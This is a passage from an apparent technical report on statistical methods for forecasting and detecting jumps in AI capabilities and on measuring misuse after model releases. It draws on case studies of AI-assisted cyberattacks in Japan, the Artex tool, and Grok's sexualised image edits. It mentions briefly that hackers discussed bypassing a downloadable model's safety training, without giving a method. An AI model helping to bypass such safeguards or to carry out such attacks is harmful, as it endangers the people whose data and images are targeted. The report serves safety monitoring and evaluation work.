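1. The loss fell by 0.10 over the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.08 over the second, so each drop is 80% of the one before. The next two drops are 0.064 and 0.051, which gives a loss of 0.705.
2. Rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, then take log-odds. The results are −3.75, −2.25 and −1.05. They rise by 1.5 for every 0.1 that the loss falls, and would reach zero at a loss of 0.75. So k is −15 and L₀ is 0.75.
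3. A loss of 0.705 then gives log-odds of 0.68, and a score of 75%.

Small errors in the first step lead to large errors in the forecast. If the third run's loss had been 0.825 instead of 0.820, the same curve would have given a forecast of 69%.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this kind of forecasting well known. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It did so shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

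It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on the HumanEval programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast skipped the loss and used one formula, in which C is compute and α and k are fitted:

−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

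Forecasting a dangerous new ability would be harder. OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, which excluded any problem that small models never solved. Extrapolation can also get the direction wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How often task scores follow the forecast

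Later results are mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's forecast for one science test, ARC Challenge, was only slightly too low when extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute. Bhagia and colleagues forecast eight tasks for two models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small run, and missed by about 4 points on average. Their score forecasts tended to be worse for tasks whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of a small run (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks), so this fluctuation can serve as a warning sign.

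Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

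The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and some of the irregular tasks may be predictable under other conditions. For example, scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but showed a clearer trend in a group with a wider range of losses.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the need for two steps. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores directly to compute, using nearly the same formula as OpenAI. Their typical relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for two-step forecasts. The advantage may be smaller, since the direct formula's average error over all twelve of their benchmarks was 4.7%. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with errors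 above 30 points when they skipped the loss. But Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 at most, kept the ratio of training data to parameters fixed, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. A developer who meets those conditions can probably use the direct formula. Neither result justifies much confidence in forecasts over a hundredfold range unless the developer first tests the method on existing models.

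All these methods assume that the training data stay the same. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models trained with equal compute but different data get different scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data are fixed. If a developer changes the data mix partway through a run, a gap between the score and the forecast may come from the new data.

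Newer methods use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on the losses for individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 2.04%, compared with 3.29% for the usual S-shaped curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) measures how well a model predicts each word of experts' written reasoning. Rankings based on these measurements had a 0.81 correlation with models' true ranking on reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss. The measurements also change smoothly during training, so researchers can extrapolate them from early checkpoints.

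### Identical runs that end differently

Even a correct forecast of the average across training runs can be far off for a single run. One source of variation is the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they rarely see how much the seed matters.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from 200 random seeds on addition and 250 on counting, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

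The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they made 80 copies of an already trained one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset the last layers of each copy to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or higher, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. A version three times the size did not split at the 10% mix. In a third experiment, with 80 random seeds, some models learned the correct grammatical rule for forming English questions and others learned a simpler, wrong one.

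These groups of runs remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the test answers, so all-or-nothing grading, which can create sudden jumps, does not explain them. The loss on the training text, however, formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that loss couldn't tell which group a run was in.

The evidence comes from small or partly reset models. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so that result is also less dramatic than it sounds. The low group had mostly failed to learn the answer format, and many in the high group had learned little more than that. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether its skills split in the same way.

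If they do, a developer who trains one large model once should expect that its score may be surprisingly high or low. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%, and the share of successes rises from 40% for a small model to 60% for a large one. The average score then rises from 42% to 58%. But a developer with one run of each size has a 36% chance of seeing an 80-point leap (0.6 × 0.6), a 48% chance of seeing no change and a 16% chance of seeing an 80-point drop. After a leap, the large model would really have the skill, but the developer could not conclude that its size or a new training method had produced it, since another seed might have failed.

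When small runs' scores on a skill fall into separate groups, the developer should forecast two outcomes and give each a probability, because almost no run scores near the average. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint with the data in a different order takes less compute than a full new run and gives some idea of how much the outcome depends on luck. Scores on a broad index are less likely to split this way, as long as the separate skills succeed or fail independently.

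### Checking every checkpoint

Testing many checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely, just as searching many dates for a break does. If the forecast is correct, twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

Dividing the 5% by twenty fixes this, but each score must then be 2.8 standard errors above the forecast instead of 1.6. A modest, lasting improvement might never reach that on any single test. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead:

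Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the latest score minus its forecast, in standard errors. The 0.5 makes the sum S drift back to zero when scores match the forecast, and works well for detecting improvements of about one standard error. The developer investigates when S passes a limit, here 4.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
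| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

No single score is significant even at the uncorrected 5% level, but the chart raises an alarm at checkpoint 7. With a limit of 4 and normally distributed noise, a false alarm occurs about once every 340 checkpoints, so the chance of a false alarm within twenty checkpoints is roughly 5%.

That rate assumes a correct forecast and independent errors. If the forecast is one standard error too low throughout, the chart will raise an alarm after about eight checkpoints even if the model never jumps. Reusing the same questions has a similar effect, because questions that happen to suit the model raise its score at every checkpoint. One remedy is to average the gap between score and forecast over the first few checkpoints, then start the chart and subtract that average from each later gap.

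An always-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the developer checks the results. Suppose the forecast accuracy is 60% and the developer wants to detect a rise to 70%. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct answer to a new question multiplies the score by 0.7/0.6, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.4. If the true accuracy is still 60%, the average multiplier is 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true accuracy is 70%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 140 questions.

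This test is slow to detect a late jump because its product includes every earlier question. After 500 questions at the old rate, the product has typically fallen so low that detecting a jump to 70% would take about 660 more questions. A cumulative-sum chart never falls below zero, so it detects a late jump faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. For a single training run, the chart is better for routine monitoring, and an always-valid test on fresh questions is a good way to confirm its alarms.

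### Reinforcement learning and other late stages

Most of these forecasts cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. In 2023 this later training made little difference on some tests. For example, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later training matters more for reasoning models, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can reshape scores and may need different formulas. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) groups models by pretraining compute even though their later training differs, so its approach is better suited to forecasting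 a range of scores than a single score.

Progress during reinforcement learning is also hard to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasting methods could predict 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each run. A score of 0 means no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means a perfect forecast. For loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. For reinforcement learning reward curves, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably identify failing runs in advance. Reward is not a benchmark score, but developers should still expect wide prediction intervals during reinforcement learning, and therefore expect to miss moderate jumps.

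Including similar past runs improves forecasts, at least for loss curves, where it cut the error by 39%. It therefore makes sense to start a new forecast at each training stage, based on the same stage of earlier models, and to test the model just before and just after each switch between stages.

Some rises in performance at the end of pretraining are routine. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the loss then falls quickly. A checkpoint from before this change looks weak, so the improvement at the next one can look like a jump. Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had stopped partway through its planned schedule. To allow for this effect, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate before comparing it with the forecast. Late training can also change a model enough that tests of an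 early checkpoint no longer describe the released version, as happened with Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

### Testing schedules in safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies cover the timing of evaluations, including tests during training. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, discusses how to choose which training runs need fuller tests and which early indicators to watch. The companies' own commitments are less strict than a fixed testing schedule.

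Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the procedure described here. After a post-training run, Google tests various checkpoints for a material increase in capability since the last version it fully assessed. It sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* included a plan to evaluate, before and during training where appropriate, any leading model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

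Google's original 2024 framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but Google's current risk process has no set interval. Even a sixfold interval is wide. In the made-up example, the last sixfold increase raises the expected score from 64% to 75%, so ordinary progress would add 11 points between two tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties its reporting deadlines to models in use. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. A checkpoint that is not in use does not trigger this 30-day deadline.

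OpenAI's rules depend more directly on what happens during training. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can apply that rule in time only if it tests unfinished models, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* merely allows for risk assessment during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI now goes beyond its existing framework by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

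## Estimating a change in misuse after a release

Tests on checkpoints can show that a model can help with a cyberattack. Analysts can count how often people use it that way only after its release. They can compare misuse counts before and after a release much as they compare benchmark scores, but they see only the cases that somebody detects and reports, and the number of people using AI keeps growing.

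### A regression for counts

For counts, the interrupted time series equation describes the logarithm of the expected number of cases:

log(expected cases) = log(use) + a + b·t + d·(after release) + g·(time since release)

"Use" is the number of users or requests in each period. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling use doubles the predicted number of cases, and the other terms describe the misuse rate. As before, a is the starting level, b the old trend, d the level shift and g the slope change. Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, each effect multiplies the rate, so a d of 0.41 multiplies it by e^0.41, or about 1.5.

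Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and 200 known cases of fraud in the month before a release, then 15 million users and 450 cases in the month after. Cases have risen 2.25-fold, but cases per million users have risen only 1.5-fold, from 20 to 30. If this rate was already growing by 10% a month, the release accounts for a factor of 1.5/1.1, or 1.36, and d is 0.31. The choice of denominator can reverse the result: if the average user also sends twice as many requests after the release, misuse per request has fallen by a quarter.

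The simplest model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that cases occur independently. The variance then equals the mean, so a month with 100 expected cases has a standard deviation of 10. Real misuse comes in bursts, so counts vary more than the model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. In an extreme case, Japanese businesses reported 57% more personal data breaches than the year before, and the regulator attributed the increase to a break-in at one company, MKSystem, which runs personnel software for others (The Japan News, *Personal Info Leak Cases Hit Record High in Japan in FY 2024*, 2025). If the variance is four times the mean, the standard deviation is 20, and a rise from 100 cases to 130 is 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3. Analysts can estimate the ratio of the variance to the mean from counts before the release and multiply the Poisson standard errors by its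 square root.

Estimating seasonal effects requires separate terms, such as one for each calendar month, and at least two years of data. Without these terms, the analysis may attribute Christmas shopping fraud to a model released in November. Errors in neighbouring weeks also tend to be correlated, because a criminal campaign can last for weeks. If the correlation between one week's error and the next is 0.5, a year of weekly counts contains about as much information on the average rate as 17 independent weeks (52 × 0.5/1.5). Analysts can model the correlation or use standard errors that allow for it.

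### When the detector improves

A developer may install a better misuse detector on the day it releases a model. In this example, nothing changes except the detector.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% |
| Detected cases | 400 | 800 |

The regression would estimate d as ln 2, or 0.69, which is a statistically significant doubling of misuse. More data would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The analyst can correct it by dividing each count by the share of misuse detected, which gives 1,000 both times and therefore no change.

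That share is itself an estimate. If the old detector found between 35% and 45% of cases and the new one between 75% and 85%, actual misuse could have fallen by as much as 18% or risen by as much as 20%. Reviewing random conversations by hand is the most direct way to estimate the share, but if one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, reviewers must read a million to find about 100 cases.

An easier method is to estimate the total number of misuse cases from the overlap between two detectors that work in unrelated ways. Suppose one finds 400 cases, the other finds 500, and 200 cases appear in both lists. The first detector found 200 of the second's 500 cases, or 40%, so its 400 cases imply a total of 1,000. If both detectors tend to catch the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

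A simpler way to avoid the problem is a bridge run, in which the developer keeps the old detector running on the new traffic for a few months. In the example, the old detector would still find 400 cases, which would show that the doubling came from the new detector. This works as long as misusers don't change their methods in a way that only the old detector misses. The developer also needs to check for false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will produce 1,000 false cases in every 10 million conversations, as many as the actual cases in the table.

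### Other explanations and how to check them

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| More users | Divide by users and by requests, and report both |
| Better detection | Run the old detector on new traffic |
| Publicity | See whether reports of unrelated harms rose too, and count severe cases separately |
| Reporting delay | Date cases by when they happened, and compare months after the same waiting time |
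| Staged access | Date the event separately for each group that got access |
| Attackers switching models | Add up misuse across all models |
| Other releases in the same weeks | Look for users who got only one of them, or treat the releases as one event |

Reporting delay usually hides a rise. If people report 60% of cases in the month they happen, 30% a month later and 10% after that, a steady 100 cases a month will look like a fall to 60 in the latest month. Dividing that month's count by 0.6 corrects for the delay, unless publicity has made people report faster.

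Staged access can rule out a model as the cause of a rise in misuse. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a select group of companies. Unless someone stole or leaked access, the model can't have caused a rise in ordinary crime that spring.

Switching between models matters most when they are easy to replace. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass the safety training of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without a commercial provider. If criminals moved to it from a chatbot, the chatbot's developer would see misuse of the chatbot fall while total misuse stayed the same.

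The releases of spring 2026 were also too close together for an analyst using monthly counts to attribute a rise in May to any one of them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a version for security work on 7 May.

### A surge in reported software flaws

By May 2026, 21 large software organisations were publishing more than three times as many serious flaws as in 2025. Of the available counts, this one seemed to show Mythos Preview's effect most clearly, but it measured defence rather than misuse. Companies were mostly finding these flaws in order to fix them, which may prevent attacks, and Anthropic was subsidising the search.

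The rise continued. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws from the same organisations in June and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the announcement was about 490, up from about 440 in an earlier version of the data because people keep rescoring old flaws.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also gives monthly totals for all organisations, which allow a small interrupted time series analysis. The forecasts below extend a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the monthly counts from January 2025 to February 2026. The fit excludes March because some companies were already using Mythos Preview then.

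| 2026 | Serious flaws | Compared with 2025 average | Forecast | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2,926 | +79% | 1,800 | 2,690 |
| April | 2,561 | +57% | 1,820 | 2,740 |
| May | 3,247 | +99% | 1,840 | 2,800 |
| June | 4,125 | +152% | 1,860 | 2,870 |

March, before the announcement, was above the limit, April was within it, and every month from May to November was above it. If the fitted period includes March, the line is steeper and more uncertain, and June is the first month above the limit. The series therefore clearly left its old trend in 2026, but without a clean break in April. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) reports a separate count for 20 companies, in which the rise was already under way in February.

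Companies often publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it, which further blurs the timing. Changes in record-keeping can also produce a false jump in the count. When the Linux project began issuing its own vulnerability records in February 2024, it added thousands of entries for bugs it had already fixed. On 15 April 2026, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, the US standards agency NIST announced that it would no longer analyse every reported flaw. This change is unlikely to explain the surge, because it would leave more flaws without a severity score and so lower the count of serious ones.

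As a rough comparison, organisations outside the list of 21 published about 2,575 serious flaws in June, at least 58% more than their monthly average in 2025. The surge therefore extended well beyond the large companies on the list. Other AI tools, more searching for flaws, and looser reporting could all have contributed.

In curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor security flaw and about twenty ordinary bugs. curl's lead maintainer explains on the blog daniel.haxx.se that earlier AI tools had led to more fixes because the easy bugs had not yet been found. The number of flaws found depends on the tool's ability, the money spent and the number of flaws left. The count can therefore fall even as a tool improves, or rise sharply when people run an ordinary tool on software nobody has checked.

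### Japan's data breaches

Japan's figures for autumn 2026 cover real attacks. They come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), which lists reports of personal data leaked through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
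| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was 9.2 times the average for April to June. That ratio overstates the jump because reports were already increasing. A log-linear trend fitted to April through September predicts about 160 reports for the 16 days, so the actual count of 830 is about five times the forecast. September may already have been affected, and if the trend is fitted only through August, the forecast falls to about 140 and the ratio rises to about six.

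Chance can't explain October's count, which was 670 above the forecast. In the six earlier months, the variance around the trend was about 1.8 times the Poisson value. Even if the true factor were 10, the standard deviation for the October count would be about 40.

Changes in reporting could explain some of the increase. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the cybersecurity minister appealed to the public about the leaks on 6 October, and the government warned businesses on 9 October. Such warnings prompt companies to search their records. A company and its contractor may also both report the same event. The figures are preliminary, and 24% of October's reports gave no number of people affected, compared with 3% of April's.

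Large leaks provide a partial check, because a company is less likely to overlook one. At the April-to-September rate, we would expect 1.7 leaks affecting over a million people in 16 days, but there were 22. Better reporting of small incidents can't account for that increase, though several of the 22 reports could concern the same break-in.

A second count also shows a large increase, but a smaller one than the regulator's, which suggests that duplicates may matter. Japan's MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, a Turkish summary of that newspaper's reporting. The regulator's daily rate rose 414% between September and early October.

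### Control series and negative controls

The United States can serve as a control series for Japan's breaches, because a worldwide increase in attacks would have raised both countries' counts and left the ratio between them unchanged. The analyst David Gibson, cited by TRT Haber, found that Japan had about half as many reported attacks per person as the US from January to September, but 43% more than the US in October. The ratio rose by a factor of about 2.9 (1.43/0.5).

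A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect but other explanations would. AI hacking tools don't cause hospitals to post documents to the wrong patient, so such mistakes can serve as a negative control for a rise in hacking. According to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, mistakes of this kind made up many of the 19,417 breaches reported to the Japanese regulator that year. If companies had only become more willing to report breaches, reports of misdirected post should have risen along with reports of hacking.

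The spring figures allow a version of this test. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) gives a total of 6,101 breach reports for those months, up 26% on the average of the previous four quarters. *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, gives 1,256 reports of unauthorised access over those four quarters, or 314 a quarter. The 514 such reports for April to June 2026 were up 64% on that average. If a change in reporting habits caused the whole 26% rise, reports of unauthorised access would still be up 30% after adjusting for it (1.64/1.26). Reporting habits could explain October as well only if reports of misdirected post had risen about fivefold.

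### What ties the attacks to AI

Evidence that AI caused the rise comes from investigations of individual attacks, not from these comparisons. GMO Cybersecurity traced attacks to six servers, all running Artex, a Chinese program that uses AI to test computer systems for weaknesses. *Chinese AI Tool Likely Used in Cyberattacks on Japan Firms*, a Jiji Press report, adds that eight of the targeted companies disclosed breaches in September and October, and that GMO blamed one group for several of the incidents.

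Eight companies account for about 1% of 830 reports. The same group probably attacked other companies, but GMO's evidence doesn't show how many of the remaining reports involved Artex or any other AI tool. The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks* reports that the cybersecurity minister said on 20 October that the government was still analysing whether attackers had used AI. Six days later, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged it highly likely that they had.

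Even a proven link to Artex would not show which model was used, because Artex is the software around a model, like the scaffolds that evaluators use. The published findings don't show which model was behind these attacks either. The rise could come from a better model, better software around an old one, or one group's decision to attack Japan. GMO found that the six servers targeted Japan almost exclusively, which suggests that such a decision is at least part of the explanation, since models and software are available everywhere.

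South Korea's breach reports also rose, from 447 in all of 2025 to 1,019 in the first ten months of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *AI 해킹 확산에 개인정보 유출 신고 1,019건…작년 두 배 넘어* (2026). That is 2.7 times as many per month. Investigators have linked Artex to attacks on Korean banks since late September, but a ten-month total can't show whether reports rose then or earlier. A Korean official attributed part of the increase to break-ins at suppliers, and one such break-in can generate many reports.

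### The UK's "marked rise"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but gave no number (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The statement is useful evidence because the agency sees incidents that never become public, but nobody can calculate a rate or an error from it.

The NCSC's annual figures end just before the rise. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC gave support in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. A year earlier it had handled 429 incidents, and Security on Screen's *NCSC* puts the nationally significant ones at 204. If the categories stayed the same, nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year when AI models became much better at hacking, but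 a stricter definition could also explain the fall. An annual count can't show whether attacks increased in the autumn. Monthly figures with fixed definitions would be far more informative.

Differences in how easily attacks are detected are likely to distort the UK evidence too. The NCSC described attacks with Artex and similar tools as noisy and easy to spot. If defenders notice 80% of these attacks but only 40% of manual ones, a switch from manual attacks to these tools will double the number they notice, as in the detector example. If attackers later adopt stealthier tools, the count could fall while attacks continue.

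The number of machines running tools like ARTEX may serve as a denominator for this kind of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites the company Infrawatch, which found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 machines. Repeating the scan every week would show whether attacks rose because more people ran the tools or because each tool did more damage. Legitimate security testers also use these tools, so the number of machines can't be treated as the number of criminals.

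### Features switched on and then restricted

The evidence is stronger when a developer introduces a feature and later restricts it. If the feature causes misuse, the misuse rate should rise after the introduction and fall after the restriction. A confounder could produce the same pattern only if it began and ended at the same times. The regression needs a second pair of terms for the restriction date, and analysts should fix both dates beforehand.

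Developers usually restrict a feature when misuse is at its worst, which weakens the design. If misuse was going to fade anyway, the restriction will seem to have reduced it. Misuse may also move elsewhere. Artex's developer closed access to its code in October 2026 after South Korea linked the tool to attacks, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026). But people who already had a copy could keep using it, and in late November the NCSC still described it as the predominant tool of its kind. A steady attack rate after October would therefore be weak evidence about whether Artex had caused the earlier rise.

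Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is a better-known case. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any posted photograph, and many asked it to undress women. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced a block on sexualised edits of real people on 14 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 of children. It classified a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women out of 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The Center counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days and used a broader definition. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between the totals,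 because a sample of 20,000 is enough to estimate a share of 65% to within about 0.7 percentage points. The Center's estimate for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging ages would add to the uncertainty.

The New York Times also counted about 312,000 Grok images of all kinds in the previous nine days. Even if all of them had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold. This lower bound still combines the effects of the feature and of publicity, because Elon Musk, who owns X, drew attention to the feature on 31 December by posting an edited picture of himself in a bikini.

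Both estimates end before the restrictions took effect, so neither measures what they achieved. To measure that, an analyst would need daily samples from before and after each restriction, all classified by the same rule. The samples would have to include Grok's separate app, where users could still make images after the first restriction. If the analyst counted only public posts on X, a shift to the app would look like a drop in the number of images made.

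### Estimating AI use without identifying each case

A total can sometimes reveal AI use even when nobody can tell which individual cases involved it. Kobak and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to estimate how many scientific abstracts were written with the help of AI. They borrowed it from studies of excess deaths, which compare all deaths during a pandemic with the number expected without one, and so don't depend on the cause written on each death certificate.

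They measured how often each word appeared in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the change from 2021 to 2022 forward by two years to estimate its frequency in 2024 without chatbots:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

Kobak and colleagues left 2023 out of their forecast of word frequencies because authors were already using ChatGPT by then. If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022, the forecast for 2024 is 4.6%. If the word then appeared in 10% of 2024 abstracts, the excess is 5.4% of all abstracts. Words such as "delves" rose far above their forecasts. They combined such words into groups and counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. From this, they concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

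The result is a lower bound because an author can use AI without any of these words appearing, and it depends on the forecast. As a placebo test, the same method can be applied to years before chatbots existed, when it should find little excess. It did find excess words during the COVID pandemic, but they were mostly about the disease, while those of 2024 were mostly stylistic. The method will become less reliable as people start using chatbots' words in their own writing or learn to avoid them.

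Using AI to polish an abstract usually isn't misuse, but the same approach could work for scam emails or attack logs. An analyst would need a large archive from before the release and a feature that AI tools produce more often than people do. The archive must also come from a stable source, because if a spam filter changes what it keeps, the mix of words will change even if AI use doesn't.

### What developers' own reports count

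Developers have the best data on misuse of their models, but their threat reports mostly describe individual cases. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 reports described selected operations in detail. These reports show which kinds of misuse occur but can't show whether misuse became more common, because they omit how many users or requests the investigators covered and what share of misuse they caught.

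Reports of child abuse material are closer to a time series. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024, a 79-fold increase. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown about fourfold, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. OpenAI had also expanded its capacity to review reports and added more ways to upload images. Without an estimate of how much these changes increased detection, nobody can tell how much of the 20-fold rise came from a change in users' behaviour.

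Security companies' figures have similar gaps. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This category is based on who the attackers are, so the total can rise without any extra attacks. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using AI to write its emails, all 100 could move into the category. CSIS notes that most of the attacks used existing methods.

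A developer could let outsiders calculate a misuse rate and check whether it changed when a new model came out by adding four monthly numbers to its misuse reports: detected cases, total requests, the estimated share of misuse detected, and the number of cases the previous detector would have found. The developer would not have to reveal how its detector works, but it might be reluctant to publish how much misuse the detector misses.

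## Finding out what caused a jump

A break test can show that scores left their old trend, and roughly when. It can't identify the cause if several things changed at about the same time, as they usually do when a developer builds a new model. For example, a developer might use more training compute and a new training method for the same release.

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 104 |
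| New method | 103 | 110 |

Outsiders see only the old model, at 100, and the new one, at 110. If the developer trained the other two versions, it would learn that extra compute alone adds 4 points and the new method alone adds 3. The remaining 3 points appear only when the developer uses both. So the method contributed 3 points if the analyst adds it first and 6 if second, and both answers are correct.

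### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Who can get the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | The gain mostly disappears when the new method gets only the old compute | The developer |
| A larger model | A smaller model trained with the same compute scores lower | The developer |
| A new method | The new method beats the old one at equal compute | The developer |
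| More computation per answer | The gain shrinks when both models get the same token budget | Anyone with access to both models |
| Training aimed at the tested skills | The gain is small on tasks the developer didn't train for | Anyone with access who knows what the developer trained on |
| AI assistance in research | Researchers work faster with AI, and the help came early enough to matter | The developer, in part |

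Equal-compute runs and ablations give the clearest evidence of what caused a jump. In an ablation, the developer removes one ingredient, retrains the model and measures how far the score falls. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a frontier training run for this, so they mostly ablate small models, and may miss ingredients that have a large effect only in large models.

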